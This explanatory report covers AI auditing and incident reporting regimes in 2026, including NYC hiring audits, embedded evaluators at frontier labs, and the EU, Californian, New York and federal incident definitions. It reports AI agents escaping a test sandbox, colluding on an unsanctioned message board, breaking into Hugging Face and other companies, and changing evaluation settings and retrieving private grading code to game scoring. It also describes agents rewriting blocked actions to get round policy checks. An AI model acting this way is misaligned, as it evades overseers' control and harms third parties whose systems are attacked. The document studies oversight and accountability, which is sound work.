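Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse auditors access, because developers can control the access instead. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. International nuclear inspectors already visit facilities under similar terms. With remote access, an auditor could still reconstruct the model from some combinations of its internal values. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, but someone else has to rule on the objections so that the developer can't use them to block the audit.

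Long agent runs make all five conditions harder to meet. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. Nian and colleagues note that if the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the message was routine or an attempt to get round the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers log rejected plans and reasoning as well as actions. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever coordinates them responsible for keeping the records consistent.

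An approval in the log may prove little if the agent wrote the entry. Zhao proposes having a separate server record each approval, tied to the exact recipient and attachment. This would show that someone using the approver's account approved that email, though not that the person read it. A second record of the whole run also has gaps. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it captured only whether the last program had succeeded or failed, not the text the program produced. Those runs lasted at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well comparing this record with the log would work for an agent that runs for days.

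## What audits of AI systems have found

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to commission an independent audit every year of any automated tool that they rely on heavily to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The audit checks for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city can fine employers that don't comply.

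The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. Suppose the employer that asked a chatbot to pick 20 of 300 CVs had 150 applications from women and 150 from men, and the chatbot picked 8 women and 12 men. It selected 5.3% of the women and 8% of the men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can meet the audit duty by publishing the 0.67. With so few picks, the ratio isn't proof of bias, because a tool that ignored sex would pick 8 women or fewer about one time in four.

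The law leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from particular periods if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and demographic coverage among the problems they met in collecting and analysing audits under the law. They work for a firm that sells auditing software but would have little commercial reason to invent these problems.

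### Why nobody could count the violations

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or can overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Employers decide whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to publish their decision. An employer with no audit on its website might use no automated tool, use one that it believes the law doesn't cover, or be breaking the law.

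Of the 391 employers, 18 published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because the number required to do so is not known. If 10% of the employers used a covered tool, 18 of 39 complied, or 46%. If 60% did, 18 of 235 complied, or 8%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

Nearly all the audits that researchers located reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result could also have decided that its tool fell outside the law and published nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

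The New York State Comptroller later audited the city agency that enforces the law, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one.

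This is close to a real version of the two-inspector test. If the 17 instances were at separate companies and included the one the city found, the two reviews would have agreed on 16 of 32 companies, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. The Comptroller's cases were only "potential" violations, because reviewers cannot tell from a company's website how its managers use a score.

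Complaints are a weak substitute for inspections here, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. It also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

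A simpler fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered tool. Publishing neither would then be a visible breach. Some employers would sign false statements, but an inspector could check a sample. The EU's exemption for listed systems works in a similar way.

### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

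The EU's Digital Services Act is clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover, among other things, the recommender systems that choose what users see.

Article 37 sets rules on auditor independence. An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform still chooses the auditor. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work in the first round. EY, for example, audited Facebook and Instagram, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, a specialist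 firm.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why if it cannot reach one. In the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. A firm might understandably worry about contradicting a regulator, but without an opinion, readers have no independent view of the most disputed duties.

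Auditors also had difficulty with vague duties. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors, and auditors needed a more definite standard to test against. The Commission's audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who adopts a weak benchmark can truthfully report that the platform met it.

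The follow-up duty is much more measurable. A platform that receives an audit opinion that is not fully positive has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, and it must justify any it rejects. The public can therefore see what platforms promised to change. Evidence that the audits made users safer is harder to find, partly because the Commission was investigating several platforms at the same time. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over matters including its verification badges and advertising archive. The fine is not good evidence that the audits worked, because the Commission had announced its preliminary findings in that case in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

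### Evaluators inside frontier developers

Outside evaluators of frontier models have mostly queried the models before release. They could not see how developers monitored the AI agents their own staff used. This gap became hard to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, which took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

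The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised larger programmes in September. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' internals. Their terms differ considerably:

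| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with no announced end date | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control; six staff for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
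| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Samples of model versions, outputs and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
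| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to get OpenAI's confirmation or check the monitoring records itself before publishing that. The rule keeps unverified remarks out of public reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

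The restriction on unreleased models is harder to defend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. The public would therefore learn about problems in models it can already test, but not in the model that only OpenAI can use. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused.

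Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

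Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's research staff. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering support than to an audit against stated criteria.

### What METR found at Anthropic

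METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what auditors can find with deep access. Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate, among other things, how much AI speeds up its own research. That estimate matters because a developer whose models help build better models might improve them faster than its safety work can keep up.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of the February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing of questions and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

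METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts the range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

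METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

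Anthropic's public wording was literally true of an acceleration figure of 1.97, but a reader could reasonably have assumed 1.3 or 1.5 and would not have known that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. An auditor who checked only whether the sentence was false would have passed it. METR could show that the sentence understated the acceleration because it had read the estimate behind it.

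In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different number from the same material.

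Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so it may be premature to talk of auditing such claims. The dispute over 1.97 lends this some support, because METR could pin down the discrepancy only where Anthropic had stated a number.

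### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

A reader told only that "independent experts audited the model" can't tell whether they spent an afternoon sending it queries or six months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), a paper from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The lowest level, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit that takes much of the company's information on trust. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors do not yet have all the methods the top two levels would need.

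Accountants make a similar distinction between a "review" of a company's accounts, which gives limited assurance, and a full audit, which requires much more testing and gives reasonable assurance. The AI scale would help buyers and regulators in the same way, provided they remember that it measures how thorough an audit was, not how safe the model is. A model that has had an AAL-3 audit may have been found dangerous, and may be less safe than one that was never audited.

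Legislators have also started to require audits of frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, under which large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments. The sponsors want one national standard instead of separate state laws.

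Some of the companies the bill would regulate support it, including OpenAI (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

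Fathom's broader proposal is for governments to license private verifiers. The government would set minimum standards for expertise and independence, and could withdraw the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe systems. This could expand auditing capacity faster than hiring thousands of government inspectors. But if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the most lenient one may get the most work, and the government may not notice until one of that verifier's clients has a serious accident.

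### Who pays, who chooses and who may redact

Some argue that company-run audits cannot be independent because an auditor that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. A company can create that need by paying the auditor, choosing it or controlling what it may publish. Frontier developers currently do at least two of these things, so their auditors have a reason to be lenient even if they are honest.

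The premise that the audited company pays its auditor is the easiest to address. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude those that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But donations may not pay for audits of every high-impact system in use, and a hospital supplier's auditor will usually expect a fee.

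Companies still pay their own financial auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from consulting and other services for Enron as from the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to their clients, putting a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them, and creating a public board, which AI auditing lacks, to inspect their work. In 2023, the board found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but 46% is still sobering for a profession with detailed standards and more than a century of practice.

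*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors report differently when they are chosen and paid differently. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others re-measure a sample of their readings. The share of factories falsely reported as compliant fell by 80%, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than deception by an AI model. Still, the experiment is the strongest evidence that what auditors report depends on who hires them.

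OpenAI chose the four organisations, must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. A company has legitimate reasons to screen people who will see valuable secrets, but it doesn't need to pick the auditor to do that.

Bank examination avoids this problem. In the United States, a public agency sends its own examiners into a bank, some of them permanently, and the bank cannot refuse them or replace them with friendlier ones. National banks pay for this through compulsory fees to the agency, which suggests that payment does little harm when the payer cannot choose the examiner. But independent examiners can still find problems that go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve had not made it fix the problems in time.

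The premise about redaction is the hardest to answer, because some secrets are worth protecting. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this. Bank examiners' reports are even less public than METR's because they are confidential by law, but the examiners' agency reads them in full and can order the bank to act. At OpenAI, the unredacted Transluce report goes to a committee of the foundation's board. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body, which would make the redactions less worrying.

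METR's record is some evidence against the prediction that evaluators will be lenient. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, received much deeper access in October and published further unwelcome findings in November. But this evidence comes from one evaluator and one company, at a time when the public was paying close attention to both. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Its willingness to accept criticism in 2026 does not guarantee that it would do so in a year when a bad report might delay an important release.

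Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that independent verification also needs records made as events happen. If a developer writes its account of a decision only after an auditor asks, even a government examiner would have trouble checking it. Regulators could measure auditors' leniency as the researchers in Gujarat did, by having a second auditor repeat a random tenth of all audits from the same records. If the company's own auditor passed 90 of 100 systems and the second auditor passed only 60, the regulator would know which audits to distrust.

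## Which AI failures must be reported, by whom and when

An incident report reaches a regulator only if someone inside an organisation notices a failure, decides that it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident and sends the report. These definitions differ considerably between jurisdictions, and several AI failures in 2026 met some but not others.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
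| Hazard | In the OECD's definition, an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm | A change of laboratory software removes a blood result from the hospital model's inputs |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A patient gets a falsely low score, and a nurse notices the decline in time |
| Incident | In the OECD's definition, an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm | Nobody notices for some hours, and the patient is in pain for longer than necessary |
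| Serious incident | The EU AI Act's term for a failure that leads to death or another listed kind of grave harm | The patient dies |
| Critical safety incident | The term in Californian and New York law for events that frontier developers must report | A frontier model escapes its developer's control, and someone dies as a result |
| Control incident | In US federal guidance, significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that breach limits set by its operator | A test agent breaks into another company's computers, whether or not it does any damage |

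### How the OECD and EU definitions differ

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its definitions of AI incidents in 2024 as a common reference for governments. The EU's list of harms resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold for most of them. If an AI system causes a power cut that engineers fix within two hours, the OECD would call it an incident, because its definition covers any disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU counts only disruption that is both serious and irreversible.

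The EU definition has no such qualifier for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a commentary on the Act, notes that any one of the listed harms is enough and that none ranks above the others.

Neither definition of an incident includes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts them, so its totals are not comparable with counts that follow the OECD's definition. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsettled whether to count a recurring failure once or many times. If the missing blood result harms 30 patients at six hospitals, the provider might have one incident, six or 30.

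The EU definition is also partly circular. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of the listed harms, but the Act does not define "incident". The Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance on this. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists the draft's examples of a possible incident or malfunction, which include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

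The misclassification example could greatly affect the hospital provider. Its contract requires the model to flag 85% of the 4,000 patients who deteriorate each year, so a model that exactly meets the contract still misses 600. If one miss in 20 indirectly leads to death or serious harm, that is 30 serious incidents a year. The provider could argue that an error within the declared error rate is not a malfunction. The draft's wording seems to favour reporting, but two inspectors could easily disagree.

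### What counts as a critical safety incident

Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the definitions in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
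3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A developer would therefore not have to report a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody, unless the deception category applied.

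The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. The developer has to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, whether the model was trying to subvert controls, and whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The law gives no method for measuring that increase.

California's legislators narrowed the definition by limiting certain categories to events that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state's whistleblower rules for AI companies, reproduced by FindLaw, still use a wider definition of the same term. It covers general-purpose models below the frontier threshold and includes property damage after someone steals a model's weights. A safety employee's work may therefore concern events that the employer has no duty to report.

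The definition in the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53's. An earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage.

### The main reporting duties

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed laws. The main European and American duties are:

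| | EU high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU general-purpose models (Article 55 and code of practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | Serious incident involving the model; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
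| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
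| Contents | Not listed in the article; the Commission has drafted a template | Seven items at first, then a root cause analysis and any related monitoring patterns | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
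| Secrecy | Confidential, with exceptions | Confidential, with exceptions | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| In force | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, using essentially the same definition as California and New York.

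Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets outer time limits for reporting, but within them the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate without delay, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by retraining the model.

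Article 73 has a large exception for medical devices. If the hospital model counts as one, its provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the article. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's medical device regulation, which sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. This avoids duplicate reports, but AI-related deaths may end up in a database that wasn't designed for AI. An authority that wants to count them would have to search the device reports for AI systems.

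In the EU, providers that fail to report face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. New York's RAISE Act sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act requires every frontier developer to report, but these fines apply only to those above the revenue threshold.

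### What the reports must contain

A Californian report could be very short, because the reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require the developer to explain the cause, describe the harm or say what it has done to prevent a recurrence. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk require much more. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises the reporting commitments in the code of practice. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and the developer's response and recommendations to the authorities. The developer must mark anything it does not yet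 know. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any patterns in monitoring data, such as data on near misses, that seem connected to the incident.

Under this commitment, companies therefore have to report near misses only as background to a serious incident, however many occur. The EU code lets companies group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident, which partly answers how to count recurring failures. Companies must keep the records for at least five years.

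The introduction to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code says that a developer cannot rely on reconstructing events after the harm, because by then the information may be scattered or overwritten. It also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not prevent a court from using the facts in the report.

### When the reporting period starts

At least three dates matter in an incident report: when the failure occurred, when someone detected it, and when the authority received notice. Suppose emergency staff use the hospital model for triage, so that it falls under Annex III, and no medical device or other reporting law applies. A patient dies on 3 March after a falsely low score. In a review, the hospital identifies the score as a likely cause on 20 March, and it tells the provider on 22 March. The authority receives the provider's report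 on 1 April.

The authority heard about the death 29 days after it happened, 12 days after the hospital's discovery and 10 days after the provider's. Article 73 allows 10 days to report a death, starting when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The report is therefore two days late if the hospital's awareness counts and on time if only the provider's does. A plausible reading is that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to report because it cannot reach the provider. The hospital's contract should settle the matter by requiring same-day notice, as the sample monitoring plan does.

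The 17-day delay between the death and its detection does not breach a reporting deadline in any of the four regimes. A company that monitors its systems badly will detect failures later, so its deadlines will start later. Regulators who measure only the time from detection to report could wrongly conclude that such a company reports failures promptly.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government. When it did, it emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

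California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company that waits for its own investigation might claim that it had discovered only a suspicious event until the investigation ended. New York closes most of this gap by also starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Companies can still dispute what is reasonable, but an inspector can compare the dates of internal messages with the date of the report.

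According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. None of the four reporting duties would have required Google to announce the hacks publicly, even if the hacks had qualified for reporting.

### The breach of Hugging Face

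During an OpenAI test of hacking skills in July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published its own report on the breach and, as Fischer and Presta note, allowed METR to investigate. In a brief inquiry published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

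OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but whether it had to is disputed. The breach killed and injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it does not fit easily into the EU AI Act's list of harms. Fischer and Presta call the duty unclear. They note that Commission guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report this breach but that companies may not have to report future ones.

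OpenAI has signed the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which makes the case for a duty to report stronger for it than for companies that have not signed. The code commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing, and sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies that have not signed have only the Act's vaguer list to interpret. But the code is voluntary, so departing from it does not by itself prove a breach of the Act.

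The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Office could fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, after the breach. OpenAI could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for the breach itself, while the Office could argue that the report was still inadequate after that date.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could have qualified only under the deception category.

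There is some case for applying California's law to an incident at OpenAI. In the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably doubt this, since the agents seemed mainly to be trying to raise their scores.

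California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state sued even though its officials had said the company had no duty to report the breach.

### Federal duties and voluntary practices

No general federal law requires American AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that might apply in particular cases. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules mostly apply to the company whose systems were attacked. A developer may have nothing to disclose under them if its agent attacks someone else, or if it finds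 alarming behaviour in a test that harms nobody.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, whatever its revenue, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill also includes independent audits.

The US standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) have meanwhile issued voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The government now uses "super intelligence" for highly capable AI systems. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the advice is aimed especially at models that companies have not yet released and at models with reduced safeguards. California's definition of a critical safety incident would rarely cover such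 models, because they seldom hurt anyone while they are still in testing.

Ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three on reporting are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, define their own criteria for severity, and practise their response in drills. Agreed severity scores are left for future work, so two companies could rate the same breach differently.

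The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach explicit or implicit limits, without direction from its operator or an attacker. The definition does not depend on whether the actions cause harm. If a criminal plants instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them, the resulting actions are not a control incident, because an attacker directed them. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

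The word "uninstructed" can be hard to apply to cybersecurity tests, because the operator has told the agent to hack something. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are better read as control incidents. Anthropic could say that it had instructed the models to attack, but it had not instructed them to attack real companies, and the agencies' own examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

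The definitions lead to different results for the same events:

| Event | EU serious incident | Critical safety incident in California or New York | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | No, according to Californian officials | Yes |
| Claude models enter real companies' systems during tests | Probably reportable under the code if the breach was serious | No; nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no concealment | Probably |
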